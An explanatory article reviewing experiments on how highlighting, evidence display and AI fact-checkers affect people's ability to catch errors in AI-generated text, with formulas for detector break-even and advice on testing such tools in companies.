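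Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, had 120 people choose between pairs of cars by comparing cargo space with length. Everyone used an AI search tool built on GPT-3, which is now long out of date. One group saw plain text. A second group saw measurements highlighted in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third group also saw the other measurements highlighted in green. On a task where the tool tended to give a wrong figure, 26% of people chose the right car without highlights, 53% with red only and 58% with red and green.

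The red highlights worked by prompting people to check the answer. Among participants with highlights who began by asking for the full comparison, 5 of 24 asked a meaningful follow-up question when the answer was generally reliable, and 15 of 31 did so on the task with the wrong figure. Without highlights, 2 of 19 did so on each task. But the researchers had set up the model to be accurate and confident except where they wanted an error, so the highlights mostly appeared in the right places. Even then, more than 40% of people chose the wrong car. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 93% of people using an ordinary search engine got a similar task right. That experiment used a different AI model, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that for some jobs a conventional search is safer than a highlighted AI answer.

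Green highlights did no visible harm in the car experiment. The highlights in *HoT* sped up checking but made people worse at spotting wrong answers. The 63 students, who had up to two minutes per answer, noticed 72% of wrong answers without highlights but only 55% with them. One likely reason for the different results is that wrong figures in the car experiment were usually red, while wrong answers in *HoT* had the same helpful-looking highlights as right ones.

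Highlights can improve overall accuracy while letting more of the AI's errors through. One can calculate from the *HoT* figures that highlights raise overall accuracy when the AI is right more than about 75% of the time, because people then gain more from confirming correct answers than they lose on wrong ones. If the AI is right 95% of the time, 50 of every 1,000 answers are wrong, and people would accept about 14 of those without highlights and about 23 with them. A company that cares mainly about errors should therefore count the ones that get through.

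Marking text as doubtful can also make people reject good advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Some saw red or pink highlighting on words the model had assigned a low probability.

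On the logic questions, these highlights made people significantly more likely to keep their own answer when the advice was wrong. People also tended to follow good advice less often, but not significantly so. On the bean task, the highlights significantly reduced how often people adopted good advice more or less completely. A fixed sentence reminding people to verify the advice was the only measure that improved the balance between following good and bad advice on the logic questions, but it had no such benefit on the bean task. Because a reminder needs no detector, a company should try one before it pays for highlighting.

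Bo and colleagues deliberately chose questions that people couldn't look up, so participants who saw a word marked as doubtful could do little except trust the advice less. The car buyers, however, could run another search, and Accenture's researchers could consult a database. Highlighting probably works best when readers can quickly check whether the marked passage is true.

A tool can help people check AI-generated text by showing them evidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested nine kinds of AI help for people who were checking sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model. For sentences on which the researchers' AI fact-checker was unsure, only showing search results and quotations from web pages, with no verdict, significantly improved people's average accuracy.

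When the AI's verdict was right, people with this evidence judged 79% of sentences correctly, compared with 71% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than people without help. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than those without help when the AI was wrong. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also caused overreliance. A verdict alone did no significant harm, but it didn't significantly improve average accuracy either.

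An orange highlight marks a passage as doubtful without giving a reason. In the tool that Chakraborty and colleagues envisage, clicking on a highlight could show the reviewer the relevant passage from the company's chosen sources. In the invented Tarnwick Foods draft, clicking on the chief executive's name would open the company's announcement of her departure. The reviewer could then judge the evidence and correct the name without a separate search.

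### How good the detector has to be

People helped place the highlights in the Accenture experiment, and this would be too expensive for everyday use. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared human-made with automatic highlights in a study of 42 professional translators. In the main task, 24 of them corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. They worked with no highlights, with highlights based on corrections by three other translators, or with highlights from one of two automatic detectors. One detector was trained on errors that people had marked, and the other used the translation model's uncertainty.

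The researchers planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed negations and altered numbers. Translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of them than translators without highlights. The human-made highlights were only modestly better than the automatic ones, which is encouraging for a company that can't afford to have people mark errors. However, only six translators worked with each kind of highlight, and their speeds differed so much that no kind made people consistently faster or slower.

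Most of the translators didn't think the highlights helped them find errors. Some called them distracting because they often marked correct text. Others noticed that the highlights missed errors and went back to checking every sentence, which takes longer but is sensible when the detector is unreliable.

A simple formula shows how missed errors limit the benefit:

share of errors caught = r × f + (1 − r) × u

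The share of errors that reviewers catch depends on how many the detector flags and how often reviewers catch flagged and unflagged errors. For illustration, suppose reviewers catch 54% of flagged errors, the rate at which Accenture's error-and-omission group detected omissions. If the detector flags 60% of errors and reviewers catch 10% of the rest, they catch 0.6 × 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.10, or about 36% of all errors. If it flags only 20% and reviewers catch 8% of the rest, the total is about 17%, the same as the control group's rate for omissions, so the company would gain nothing by paying for the detector.

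Highlighting helps only when r is greater than (c − u) / (f − u), where r is the share of errors the detector flags, c is the share reviewers catch without highlights, and f and u are the shares of flagged and unflagged errors they catch with highlights. With c = 0.17, f = 0.54 and u = 0.08, the detector has to flag about 20% of errors for highlighting to break even. If reviewers keep checking unmarked text as carefully as before, u equals c, and even a weak detector helps. A company can improve the result by using a better detector or by getting reviewers to keep checking the unmarked text.

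A flagging rate of 60% seems achievable, since the detectors that Sarti and colleagues tested flagged more than 62% of the planted errors, and the one based on the model's uncertainty flagged all of them. Planted errors may be easier to detect than real ones, though, and translation errors differ from false statements about companies.

The formula leaves out false alarms, which become a bigger problem as AI drafts improve. Suppose a draft contains 100 statements, five of them wrong, and the detector flags 60% of the wrong statements and 10% of the correct ones. It will mark about 12 statements in orange, and three of those will be wrong. If a better model makes only one error per 100 statements, the same detector will produce about 16 false alarms for every real error it flags. A company that upgrades its drafting AI may therefore have to upgrade the detector too.

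### What is left for human reviewers

According to UNSW BusinessThink, Gosline's team has built systems in which one AI checks another's work and suggests that the user take a second look. She said this works but gave no figures. If AI checkers become better at checking than the people they alert, a company may question whether it still needs those people.

Jain and colleagues combined an AI fact-checker's verdicts with human judgments. On 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and treated the level of agreement among usable answers as its confidence. They kept the AI's verdict where confidence was above 62% and used a majority vote of people for the other 280 sentences. The combination was 89.3% accurate, rising to 91.3% when the people could see the AI's search results and quotations.

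The improvement came from directing people to the 280 sentences where the AI was weakest. The AI was right on 60.5% of them, while the majority of unassisted raters was right on 71.3%. But the same figures imply that the AI misjudged about 236 sentences in all, including about 125 that no person would have seen because the AI's confidence was high. Reviewers who read only highlighted passages would also miss any errors in the unmarked text.

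More recent work found that people could add much less to an AI's accuracy. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected 1,886 questions on subjects including general knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. On the questions used for the comparison, GPT-5-mini alone was right 68.9% of the time, and the best simple method of combining its answers with people's reached 69.3%. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

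On the questions where the AI was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. Where the AI was wrong, their improvement wasn't statistically significant.

Both studies recruited participants online rather than from the relevant professions, so they probably understate what Accenture's researchers could add. But GPT-5-mini is a small model, and stronger ones would leave people fewer mistakes to correct. Jain and colleagues still expect people to be necessary, partly because an AI checker may have weaknesses that people don't share, and partly because people have to decide what they want from the AI. In a company summary, a reviewer might decide whether a lawsuit deserves a mention, or know about a resignation that hasn't reached the database.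 Reviewers will probably add more this way than by checking dates that software can look up.

### How to test and maintain it

Chakraborty and colleagues urge companies to run experiments before deploying an AI tool and to measure accuracy, speed and trust. Gosline told UNSW BusinessThink that companies need data on behaviour because what people say and what they do are "often worlds apart".

The other experiments support her on this. The translators corrected more serious errors with highlights, but most felt the highlights hadn't helped. In the first experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, people considered the AI tool as reliable as an ordinary search engine, although about half of them had just chosen the wrong car because of it. A company that chose its tools by satisfaction survey would have dropped the highlights and kept the AI tool that misled people.

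A company running its own trial should therefore plant known errors in real drafts and count how many remain after review. It should highlight only some of those errors, to estimate f and u, and also highlight some correct statements as false alarms. One group should see plain text, and another should see the text with only a one-line warning.

Sarti and colleagues also dealt with two of the problems that make Accenture's timings hard to interpret. They logged every editing session and removed pauses longer than five minutes, so long breaks didn't count as editing time. They also used a warm-up task to sort the translators into faster, average and slower groups, then assigned people from each group to every kind of highlight so that no condition would get most of the fast workers by chance.

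The "small delays or prompts" in the UNSW BusinessThink interview are most likely a loose description of the highlighting experiment, so a company shouldn't take them as proof that delays work. The interview doesn't name the study, but it mentions Gosline's work with Accenture just before, and the result she gives matches the experiment's.

Companies also have to keep testing after launch. Gosline and Accenture recommend constant monitoring because a model's data and outputs can drift over time. Gosline told UNSW BusinessThink that people also "acclimate quickly" and may soon stop noticing friction, so she advises companies to change their friction points over time. Bo and colleagues raise the same concern about fixed warnings, which people may learn to ignore, and suggest showing them only when error rates are particularly high. Their experiment typically took people about ten minutes, which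 is too short to show how quickly this habituation happens.

Highlighting can also stop helping because reviewers no longer need it. When Jain and colleagues ran a later round with the same pool of raters, accuracy among people working without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence from the AI no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people significantly less accurate. The raters had become better at the job rather than numb to the help, and the AI's verdicts now misled them more than they helped.

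The two problems need different remedies. A company can tell them apart by giving some reviewers plain drafts with planted errors every few months. If reviewers with highlights catch fewer errors than before, they may be ignoring the marks, and a new design or fewer false alarms might help. If reviewers with plain drafts now catch as many errors as those with highlights, the company can remove the highlights for experienced staff and keep them for new ones.
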